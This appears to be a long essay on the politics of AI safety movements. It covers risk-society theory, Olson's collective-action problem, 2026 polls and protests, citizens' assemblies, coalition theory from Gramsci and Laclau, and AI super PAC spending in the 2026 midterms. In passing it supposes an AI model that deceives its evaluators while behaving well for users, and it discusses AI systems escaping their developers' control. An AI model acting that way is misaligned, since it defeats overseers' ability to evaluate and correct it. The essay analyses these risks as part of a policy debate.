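The German sociologist Ulrich Beck offered a more general theory in *Risk Society* (1992), first published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. He thought shared danger was starting to replace shared poverty as what binds people together. In his account, people in a class society say "I am hungry!" and want a share of the pie, while people in a risk society say "I am afraid!" and want not to be poisoned.

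Beck thought nineteenth-century theorists had good reason to choose the proletariat as their political subject. But the labour movement had achieved so much that it now mostly defended its past gains. Only a population exposed to the same dangers had taken the proletariat's place. He doubted that this was enough, and asked, "Is 'everyone' capable of being a political subject?"

One problem is that people can ignore a danger they can't see, especially when they have a job and a mortgage. They may also blame a scapegoat. Beck wondered whether anxiety was an unstable basis for a movement, and whether a little reassuring information could break the movement up.

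This is a serious worry because people often need experts to tell them that they are in danger. A woman knows when she has lost her job, but she finds out that her tea contains the pesticide DDT only if a laboratory tests it, and she then has to trust the laboratory about how much is harmful. An AI model that deceives its evaluators is even harder to detect, since it may behave well for everyone who uses it. The public has to rely on experts who disagree with one another and often work for the developers.

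Beck also expected the better educated and better off to protest most about such dangers, because they have more time to inform themselves and fewer worries about money. CND fits his prediction, as the sociologist Frank Parkin found in *Middle Class Radicalism* (1968) that its earlier supporters were mostly educated and middle class. The supporters of a movement against a danger to everyone may therefore closely resemble Gouldner's New Class.

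Fear also makes it hard for a movement to show that it has succeeded. A safety campaign can only point to a disaster that didn't happen, whereas a union can show its members a pay rise. Opponents will reply that the disaster was never going to happen, and members may drift away even when the campaign is working.

Beck thought people remained unequal even when they shared a danger. In *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community* (2013), he argued that class was "too soft" a category to describe the inequality that global risks produce.

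### Olson's objection

Even if everyone understands the danger and wants the same rule, they might still do nothing, for reasons the American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A safety rule protects people whether or not they campaigned for it, so each person does best by letting others do the work. Olson used the same argument against Marx. A worker who would gain from a revolution gains just as much without taking part.

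Here is an example with invented numbers. A safety rule is worth $500 to each of 200 million people. If one of them spends an evening campaigning, the chance that the rule passes rises by one in 100 million. Her expected gain from the evening is

$500 × 1/100,000,000 = $0.000005.

A firm would lose $5 billion if the rule passed, and by lobbying it can reduce the chance of that by five percentage points. The firm's expected gain is

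$5,000,000,000 × 0.05 = $250,000,000.

The firm should therefore be willing to spend up to $250 million on lobbying, while the woman shouldn't spend even the price of a stamp. Yet the rule is worth $100 billion to the public, 20 times what it would cost the firm. The public could match the firm's $250 million if each person gave $1.25, but each would rather the others paid.

A larger danger, even the threat of death, doesn't change this much as long as the woman considers only herself and her effort hardly changes the outcome. Suppose the rule reduces her own risk of dying by an amount worth $100,000 to her. Her evening's effort is then worth a tenth of a cent to her.

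She has much more reason to go if she also cares about other people, because a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth having. Olson thought that even an unselfish person would not contribute to a large group, because her contribution would make no perceptible difference. But if she counts everyone's gain equally, the expected benefit of her going is $100 billion divided by 100 million, or $1,000. If she values her evening at $50, she should go as long as she cares about a stranger's dollar at least a twentieth as much as her own.

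So moral motives can answer Olson's objection, at least for people who care about strangers and think their effort has some chance of mattering. Even a kind person has no reason to take part if she believes the companies will win whatever she does.

Olson's own solution was for organisations to offer members something outsiders can't have, such as insurance from a union or a journal from a medical association. This can pay for lobbying, but it weakens authorisation, because a member who joined for the insurance may not support the organisation's other aims. AI campaigns have less to offer, mainly friends and a sense of purpose.

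Organisers can also help people achieve more with an evening's work. A donor can pay for an office, and paid staff can tell people which committee is about to vote. Sometimes a few committed people can do most of the work for everyone. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support rules for the most powerful AI systems. But most of the people who would benefit have probably never heard of ControlAI, and they have no authority to make it stop.

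Olson's theory also helps explain why people organise so readily against data centres. A noisy building next to a town of 3,000 people does a lot of harm to each of them, and a few dozen angry residents at a planning meeting can influence the outcome.

### What people tell pollsters

Opinion polls are a cheap way to find out what people want without waiting for them to organise. In the United States, support for regulating AI is broad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Overall, 62 percent of voters polled said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind.

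In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, published on 8 October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

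Voters gave similar answers in state and exit polls. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly 70 percent of 1,000 likely Georgia voters, interviewed by phone between 7 and 15 October, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies. In NBC's exit poll for the November midterms, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported.

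These answers give only limited support to the three safety demands. A voter who favours "stricter regulation" might want outside evaluation before release, or a ban on fake videos. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not want a law to slow it down. The best evidence for a duty to stop comes from an October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which 64 percent thought superhuman AI should either never be built or not be built until it was proven safe. Because the institute wants such a rule, the result would be more convincing if a neutral pollster found the same.

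Americans are much less sure about working with other countries. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 percent said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49 percent said it should act independently (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. An international agreement to slow development would require much more of Americans than coordination, so it has the weakest public backing of the three demands.

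People in other countries also worry about AI, but often less than Americans do, so Americans are a poor guide to what the whole world wants. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. These figures predate the incidents of 2026 and measure feelings about AI in general.

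### Agreement without urgency

AI ranks low when people have to choose between issues. In an AP-NORC survey just before the midterms, the economy and the cost of living ranked well ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Even among worries about AI, extinction came last in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll of more than 10,000 people in five countries, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

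Most American voters think AI could endanger humanity, yet they care more about the price of groceries. People can call every issue important when pollsters ask about each one separately. In the October AP-NORC survey, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control, and most also considered the environment and economic growth highly important. But a voter who agrees with all of this has only one vote. If she prefers one candidate on AI and the other on hospital bills, she will probably choose based on the bills, because they arrive every month and an AI disaster may never happen.

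The same survey found that few Americans think either party would handle AI better, so a voter who cares about the issue may also not know which candidate to choose. Others feel that nothing they do will matter. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that AI will take his job, told the pollsters' reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Politicians can therefore agree with most voters about AI, do very little about it, and still lose few votes. A smaller group that would change its vote over AI might influence them more than a large majority that wouldn't. Gun owners have had this kind of influence in the United States for decades, although most Americans favour stricter gun laws.

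Greater worry about AI also doesn't always come with greater support for rules. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's speed than people over 60. But in the Fox News poll, 69 percent of voters under 30 considered it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84 percent of those aged 65 and over. Young people may trust the government less, or want something else from it.

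### The people who march

A few groups already protest on the public's behalf. The largest, PauseAI, began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Its proposal combines the duty to stop with the international agreement. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience.

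Their protests are small. PauseAI's biggest, in London in February 2026, attracted about 300 people. In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined another campaign, Stop the AI Race, in a march on the San Francisco offices of AI companies. The campaign asked chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did too. The demand is modest, and clever if developers would prefer a shared pause to winning the race, but it does nothing about developers who would rather win.

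Transformer described the San Francisco marchers as mostly men and nearly all white. They don't represent the people in danger, or even the people who worry. The Seismic Foundation found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, says a movement without people like him can't know what would benefit them. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants to involve people whom AI has already hurt, such as graduates who can't find work and women whose images have appeared in fake pornography. He expects them to fight hardest.

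The protesters' narrow base weakens their claim to speak for the public and makes them easy to dismiss as a San Francisco subculture. They could still be right, and the first people to notice a danger are often unusual.

The analyst Anton Leicht thinks trying to build a mass movement would be a mistake. In his view, AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the mild approval of a public that hasn't thought about it much. A badly run movement could lose both. He also fears that whatever draws a crowd will push extinction off the agenda.

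An open movement risks its credibility because it can't choose who joins its discussions, and its opponents will hold it responsible for the worst participants. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

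But Leicht's alternative gives politicians little to fear. If public support is mild, they can ignore it, and experts have no way to punish them for doing so.

Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, explained in 2025 why no mass movement for AI safety had appeared. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, they wrote that a movement needs a shared grievance, a shocking event, leaders with a good story, money and a political opening. At the time, most people seemed to enjoy chatbots more than they feared AI, and nothing shocking enough had happened. The Hugging Face breach may be such an event, but it killed nobody. The share of American voters who thought AI could threaten humanity was roughly the same in October 2026 as in August 2025.

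The threat of extinction may be a poor way to recruit people. In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The lab scored each harm by how willing it made readers to act. Environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

CND grew quickly even though it warned of annihilation, but cruise missiles were kept at known sites. Women could camp outside the base at Greenham Common and count the lorries. Frontier AI has physical sites too, in its data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed having one in their community. The Georgia voters who opposed new data centres worried most about the environment, the quality of life nearby, and the use of water and electricity. A developer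 could satisfy many of them by building in a remote desert with its own power supply and still train the same model.

### Asking people directly

A government could ask people to decide, most obviously by referendum, rather than infer what they want from polls and marches. NDTV Profit reports that 43 American cities have voted to restrict data centres. A city can refuse a building permit, but it can't inspect a model or stop a company from training one in the next state.

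California could do more, because several leading developers are based there and its citizens can put a law on the ballot by collecting signatures. The legislature usually can't weaken such a law without voters' approval. If Californians approved an enforceable duty to stop, it would be better authorised and more durable than any developer's promise, though only Californians would have agreed to it.

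The companies would also campaign against it. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them treat drivers as contractors, and they won. Putting the question to voters therefore doesn't solve Olson's problem. Voters have little reason to study a complicated law when one vote is unlikely to decide the result, so they will get much of their information from whoever can afford to advertise.

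Turnout can be a problem too. Facebook once let its users vote on its policies, but the experiment failed because of low turnout, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. The last vote, in 2012, would have bound the company only if 30 percent of users took part, and fewer than 1 percent did.

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these difficulties. Organisers choose a small group by lot, so that it resembles the population in age, sex and education, and give it time to question experts before it makes recommendations. Each member has good reason to study the subject, because her voice is one of perhaps a hundred rather than millions.

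Governments and campaigners have tried this with AI. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 people chosen by lot to discuss AI over three weekends. Their participation showed that ordinary people will give up their time to discuss AI. But EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to change its main terms.

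A British panel had come closer to the demand for an international agreement. In November 2023, while governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, the campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public to follow the events around it. The panel called for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as experts and governments, though it was too small to be good evidence of what the British public thinks.

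Even an assembly of 100 people is only a rough guide to public opinion. If it splits 55 to 45, the whole population could lean the other way, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be more interested in politics or more trusting than those who don't. An assembly's conclusion is therefore most convincing when nearly all its members agree.

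An assembly also provides a test that Lukács's party lacked, because it gives real people the evidence and then asks what they think. Campaigners who believe that informed citizens would support a pause can let 100 citizens hear from both sides and see how many support one.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting an assembly chosen by lot decide for everyone. The process is meant to change its members' minds, so by the end they no longer think like the rest of the public. Everyone else would have to obey people they didn't choose and can't remove. This is a strong objection to letting an assembly make the final decision, but a weaker one to letting it write the question that voters decide. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members chosen by lot and a judge as its chair, recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional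 ban on abortion. Irish voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes giving an assembly some leverage over developers. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. It would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them.

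The scheme is clever because it puts money behind the council's decision without requiring anyone to obey it. But experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, which would give companies a chance to influence the council before it starts work. The council would also have a say only in how a model should behave, so it couldn't prevent a company from training a model that might ignore its constitution.

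No national assembly or referendum can speak for people abroad. In 2021 campaigners organised a Global Assembly on climate change, choosing 100 people by lot from around the world. An AI assembly chosen the same way would have about 18 members from India, a similar number from China and only four from the United States. It would resemble the people exposed to the danger far better than any government does. But AI companies would have no obligation to listen to it, and neither would the American and Chinese governments, which are best able to make the companies listen.

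## The case for a coalition built around a common demand

Billions of people can share a danger without forming a group that can act. Some political theorists think that no group, including civil servants and workers, represents everyone just because of its position in society. They think people have to build a group that can. For AI, this would mean bringing together people who distrust it for different reasons and finding a demand they can all support.

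### Gramsci on leading other groups

The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci worked on this problem after Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926. Turin's workers had occupied their factories a few years earlier and lost, and Gramsci thought they could not win without the peasants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he used the word hegemony for leadership that other groups accept, as opposed to rule by force.

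In *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, Gramsci described three stages in a group's political awareness. At first a shopkeeper stands by other shopkeepers, but not by manufacturers. Then the members of a whole class recognise that they share economic interests, and may demand the same legal rights as their rulers. Finally they see that other subordinate groups can come to share their interests, and start to argue on what Gramsci called a "universal" plane.

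A group that wants this kind of leadership has to make economic sacrifices for its allies, though Gramsci thought it would never give up anything essential. Turin's workers, for example, might have supported land reform for the peasants, but not if it meant leaving the factories to their owners. Gramsci criticised the moderates who unified Italy in the nineteenth century because they would not even hint at land reform, so peasants had little reason to follow them.

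Gramsci also thought that a favourable moment is useless to people who haven't prepared for it, and that a force that has been organising for a long time decides the outcome. On this view, campaigners who started recruiting only after the Hugging Face breach would have started too late to make much use of it.

But he still expected the leading group to be a class with a decisive role in the economy. AI safety campaigners have no such role, so they would need allies who have one, such as the electricians who wire data centres.

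### How separate grievances become one demand

In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe dropped Gramsci's requirement that a particular class must lead. They argued that any group might come to represent the rest, depending on how people fight their political battles. They thought people construct conflicts between classes through language and symbols (Townshend, 2016, *Laclau and Mouffe's Hegemonic Project*), and that these conflicts are not built into capitalism.

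Laclau (2005), in *On Populist Reason*, later illustrated the process with an imaginary shantytown.

1. Migrants ask the local authorities for housing. If they get it, the matter ends there.
2. If they don't, they notice that their neighbours have also asked in vain, for water, schools or a clinic.
3. The neighbours start to see the authorities as a common opponent. Their requests still have nothing in common except that nobody has met them.
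4. One request comes to stand for all the others. In Poland, the demands of a group of workers in Gdańsk came to represent a much wider opposition to the communist regime.
5. People who cared little about that request now support it because of what it represents.

Hegel thought officials held their role because of their place in society, and Marx thought the same of the proletariat. Laclau and Mouffe argue that a group that represents other groups can always lose that role.

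The common demand also becomes vaguer as more people join. In Russia in 1917, "bread, peace and land" came to express grievances unrelated to any of the three. Laclau defended this vagueness, arguing that nothing more exact could hold such different people together. His defence is reasonable for a slogan meant to overthrow a government, but a safety demand has to be specific enough for a regulator to enforce it on developers.

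A government can also break up such a movement by granting some of its demands. Laclau's example is the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote in Britain from the late 1830s. Following the historian Stedman Jones, he argued that their rhetoric suited the 1830s, when the state seemed hostile to ordinary people in everything it did. Even then the Chartists could not unite the protesters, because the middle classes preferred working within the existing system to allying with people they found threatening. In the 1840s Parliament passed more humane laws on housing, health and education. People could now hope to win a single demand without changing the whole system, and the movement broke up.

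Laclau and Mouffe claimed that a coalition creates the interests it says it represents. This may be partly true of interests based on national identity, but it is a poor account of people's interest in avoiding physical danger. If an AI system can escape its developers' control, people have an interest in preventing that, whether or not a coalition has organised them or persuaded them that the system is safe.

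### An ecological class

The French philosopher Bruno Latour and the sociologist Nikolaj Schultz faced a similar problem with the environment. Nearly everyone needs a habitable planet, but no class in Marx's sense, defined by its role in producing goods, was fighting for one. In *On the Emergence of an Ecological Class*, they instead defined a class by its concern with keeping the planet habitable, according to *Climate change as class war* (2023), a summary of their argument.

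A farmer who protects her soil and a city doctor who campaigns for clean air could therefore belong to the same class, despite their different jobs and incomes. Latour and Schultz thought this class was potentially a majority, but that its members did not yet know they belonged to it and somebody had to make them aware, partly by arguing over who was on which side. The class they describe is closer to a coalition than to Marx's proletariat.

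People who want to keep AI under human control could form a similar class. Its weakness is that almost everybody would qualify, including Amodei and Altman. Members of a class usually know whom they oppose, but here the opponents could sincerely claim to be members.

The Marxist journal Spectre objected that Latour and Schultz borrowed Marx's language without offering anything useful to organisers. Its *Class Politics in an Age of Catastrophe* mocks their hostility to production itself by pointing out that a farmer who grows her own vegetables is also producing something. An AI coalition would make the same mistake if it opposed AI in general. It would lose the support of radiologists who use AI to find tumours, and it would gain little safety because their software is not going to escape human control.

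### Six groups look for one demand

Suppose an organiser in the United States tries to unite six groups that distrust AI companies. The table simplifies what they want, since members of each group disagree among themselves.

| Group | What they want | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of data centres | Quiet, enough water and lower electricity bills | A different site, or a developer that pays for its own power |
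| Parents | Chatbots that don't harm their children | Age checks and limits on what chatbots can say to minors |
| Artists | Control over their work and payment for its use | A licensing scheme |
| Religious conservatives | Protection for family life and human dignity | Bans on AI pornography and on AI companions for minors |
| Trade unionists | Secure jobs and a say over AI at work | Bargaining rights and income guarantees |
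| People who fear loss of control | AI systems that people can always correct or stop | Enforceable limits on frontier development |

The organiser starts with the last group's demand, that no company may train a more capable model until an independent body confirms that people can control the current one. Most of the others don't object, but they wouldn't give up a weekend to campaign for it.

She tries again with a rule that no powerful AI system may go on sale until independent experts have tested it. Parents and religious conservatives like this because the experts could test for harm to children. But the new rule covers only sales, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It also does nothing for the artists or the neighbours.

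Her third attempt at a common demand is that AI companies must not write their own rules. All six groups sign it, but Amodei could too, since he says much the same. The demand now has the widest possible support, but it would not require any developer to do anything.

A public licence might work better. Companies would need one to train or sell the most powerful models, and each group could seek a licence condition that mattered to it. Electricians might accept this because the licence would apply to the model rather than the building they are wiring. Neighbours might accept it if licence holders had to pay the full cost of the electricity they use, which the AFL-CIO also wants. The people who fear loss of control would have to spend much of their time campaigning about electricity bills and chatbots. In Gramsci's terms, this would be their sacrifice, but they would keep what is essential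 to them, the regulator's power to refuse a licence.

Developers could respond by settling with the groups one at a time. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for using pirated copies of their work, and it continued to train models. If each of five groups settled for $2 billion, a developer that expected to lose $30 billion from a long delay would rather pay all five.

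Laclau noticed that groups depend less on allies when they can win their demands alone. Neighbours can win theirs at a planning meeting, and artists can win theirs in court. People who fear losing control of AI can't win much on their own, so they need the other groups in the coalition more than those groups need them.

The groups could promise to reject separate deals. Governments take combined demands seriously. Laclau recalls that Mexico's long-ruling party, the PRI, would negotiate over single demands but usually responded to a bundle of them with repression. But it is hard to ask a mother to turn down a law that would protect her son this year because it doesn't also stop a dangerous training run, and she would probably be right to accept the law.

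A partial concession can still help coalition members whose demands it leaves out. A regulator that tests chatbots for harm to children needs laboratories, trained staff and legal access to models, and a later law could require it to test for loss of control as well. Members may also adopt each other's aims. Laclau and Mouffe thought that taking part in a coalition changes what its members want. This may have happened to Weingarten, who moved from focusing on classroom AI to supporting a pause on frontier systems, but there is no evidence that working with safety groups changed her mind.

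### What different camps have signed

The broadest alliance so far came together in 2025 to oppose a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. It included conservatives who cared about states' rights, child safety groups, musicians, unions and AI safety campaigners. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen credited "massive public pressure" in a statement published by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

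These groups had an unusually easy task because they only had to agree on which words to delete. A conservative could vote for the deletion to protect Tennessee's singers while a progressive did so to protect California's safety rules. People who want a new safety law have to agree on what it should say.

Later that month the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched a People's AI Action Plan to oppose the one Trump was about to publish. The coalition included unions, writers, mothers worried about addictive media, and a group fighting pollution in Memphis. Its members shared a clear opponent in "Big Tech", but their joint aims were public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all, and few developers would object to any of these. The coalition left specific policies to its members' separate work.

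In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a more precise statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. This shows that people who agree on little else can support a demand that would bind developers. But they signed as individuals and didn't commit to doing anything if developers ignored the statement.

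Some politicians from both parties have also agreed on specific measures. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal evaluation before release. This is close to the first safety demand. The two senators have also proposed banning AI companions for minors, which is likely to be much easier to pass and might satisfy many of the parents.

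In 2026 labour groups and AI safety groups signed a letter to Congress that asked for little on safety. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, led the letter with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other organisations. Forty groups signed at first, including the teachers' and communications workers' unions, groups representing Hollywood writers and voice actors, and Encode AI, which campaigns on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute joined after the letter was sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

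The signatories wanted Congress to protect workers from discrimination, surveillance and economic harm, and to let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. They did not mention loss of control over AI. The Future of Life Institute therefore supported the unions' demands without getting support for its own. Gramsci might have recognised this as a concession a group makes to lead a coalition, but so far the unions have mostly led this one.

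The letter would also have been hard for Republicans to sign. It accused the Trump administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs" and urged a commission of House Democrats to listen to members who know about labour. A common opponent helped unite the groups that signed, but made it harder to recruit anyone who had voted for Trump.

### Two networks in the 2026 elections

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI money played a large part. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, supported candidates from both parties.

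Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25 million. Public First wants stricter regulation. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit.

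NDTV Profit gives these results.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates supported for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 | 41, with two races uncalled |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White recorded $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races, much less than the sum of the two figures in the table. The groups' own totals may include spending that the tracker leaves out.

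Leading the Future had 85 percent of its candidates elected, compared with 59 percent for Public First, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. A group that supported 40 candidates who each had a 97 percent chance of winning, and eight who each had an even chance, would expect about 43 victories out of 48 even if its money made no difference.

The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She concludes that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that contested general-election races had received only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending.

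Supporting a candidate who is already expected to win may still help a donor, because the winner may answer the donor's calls later, but even this benefit is uncertain. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation.

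The victory also hurt Leading the Future in other ways. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Its only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, also distanced himself. The group then spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state.

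### Safety, electricity or the governing party

Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the results would count as a mandate for safety only if they showed that voters wanted binding rules for developers. Voters might instead have wanted cheaper electricity or a change from Trump's party.

The result fits a vote against the governing party quite well. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that the economy mattered more to voters than AI. If safety had been decisive, Republicans supported by Public First should have done better than those supported by Leading the Future. But in *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans lost whichever network had supported them. A few close races can't settle the matter,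 but they give no sign that AI policy protected any Republican candidate from the swing against the party.

Local ballot measures are better evidence about AI, because a Republican could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. This shows that opposition to data centres is a serious political force, but not why voters oppose them, since someone who dislikes the noise, worries about water, expects higher bills or fears extinction would cast the same vote.

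Electricity prices had already changed votes in Georgia. In 2025, after a campaign about rising bills, voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates those prices.

Public First can point to two winners who have written AI laws. Scott Wiener, the author of California's frontier AI laws, won a House seat in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. Manny Rutinel of Colorado won in a more competitive district, so his victory is better evidence about the voters, but the state law he helped write is mostly about discrimination by algorithms.

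Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia may have come closest to making loss of control over AI part of a wider campaign. In his victory speech, he attacked "tech titans" for building bunkers while they warned that their AI could cause human extinction. That sentence directed both economic resentment and fear of AI at the same opponent. He won easily, but his voters may have been responding to the resentment, the fear, or neither.

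The elections therefore gave some cities a mandate to restrict data centres, but gave Congress a much weaker one on frontier AI. Polls show broad support for stricter rules, so most voters would probably accept outside evaluation. But they did not choose between outside evaluation and a duty to stop, and nobody asked them about an international agreement.

### The danger of becoming a Democratic cause

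A coalition could try to win through one party. Democrats will control the Congress that meets in January 2027, and dozens of them ran against the technology industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members will now fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than they fear AI companies' money.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats won't have them. Trump could also veto a bill, and two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override him. A binding federal law before he leaves office in 2029 therefore needs either his signature or a lot of Republican votes. Opponents only have to block a bill at one stage, so a few friendly senators may help them more than a large majority of the public helps the coalition.

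If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, some may oppose it for that reason alone. A majority of Republican voters now support stricter regulation, so the coalition has a lot of support to lose. Public First has tried to keep the cause from becoming partisan by running a separate arm for each party. It supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, has an interest in presenting regulation as difficult to pass, but he is right that it needs 60 votes, which he argues will take a broad coalition.

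The six groups don't need to share a platform to make a common demand. A church could lobby Republicans for a licensing law in the name of human dignity, while a union lobbied Democrats for the same law to protect jobs. They would need to agree on the law's text and on which parts they wouldn't trade away, but they could still disagree about Trump. This arrangement would be less satisfying than a mass movement with a common enemy, but it might win more votes in the Senate.

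### Taking money from AI companies

Public First's critics can ask whether Amodei is paying for the kind of regulation that suits Anthropic. A testing requirement might burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic, which already employs people to test its models. Amodei also opposes a complete halt to training, so a coalition that depends on his money may be reluctant to ask for one, even if most of its members want it.

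Anthropic's answer is to bar the non-profit from using its gift in elections. This prevents Anthropic from directly paying for a candidate's advertisements. But if the gift covers the non-profit's research and salaries, other donors no longer have to, and they can give to the super PACs instead.

Gramsci complained that people who ask only who profits from a movement expose scandals but explain very little. He wanted to know first who its followers were, which of its demands had wide support, and whether its methods could achieve them, and only then whether the movement would end up serving someone else. He thought financial backing strengthened a movement but was not enough on its own.

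Public First does worst on his question about followers. It has donors and candidates, but voters who support stricter rules can't choose its leaders or vote on its aims. A union's members can do both, and their dues would make a coalition less dependent on Amodei. Public First's independence will be easier to judge when a candidate it likes proposes something that would seriously hurt Anthropic, such as a year-long halt to frontier training.

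## Whether safety is one interest or several

The candidates' supporters disagree partly about whether everyone has the same stake in frontier AI safety. If everyone does, it would hardly matter whether a union, a government or a few researchers made the demand, just as any passenger can tell a pilot that the engine is on fire, because everyone on board wants to land. But if stakes differ, each of these groups speaks partly for itself and has a weaker claim to speak for others. A passenger who wants to turn back because of a storm is in that position, since someone else on board may be flying to a hospital for an operation.

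### Who bears each danger

People use "safety" to mean protection from several different dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power as separate challenges. The table adds two dangers that people already face.

| Danger | Who bears it | Who might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | In the worst case, everyone | In the worst case, nobody |
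| Misuse, such as an AI-designed virus | Anyone it reaches | People with vaccines or somewhere to hide |
| Concentrated power | Everyone outside the ruling group | The rulers and their allies, who gain |
| Lost livelihoods | People who live on wages | People who live on investments |
| Surveillance and discrimination | People whom officials and employers already distrust | People who seldom need a benefit, a loan or a job |

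Only the worst kind of loss of control would harm everyone. Concentrated power is the hardest risk to treat as a common concern, because some people want that power. A general who plans to seize power with AI needs systems that reliably obey him, so research that prevents loss of control could make his plan easier. Enforcing a slowdown could also give governments new powers to abuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule, though it expects the danger to be lower than on the present course. Someone who fears dictators more than rogue AI might reasonably accept outside evaluation but reject the treaty.

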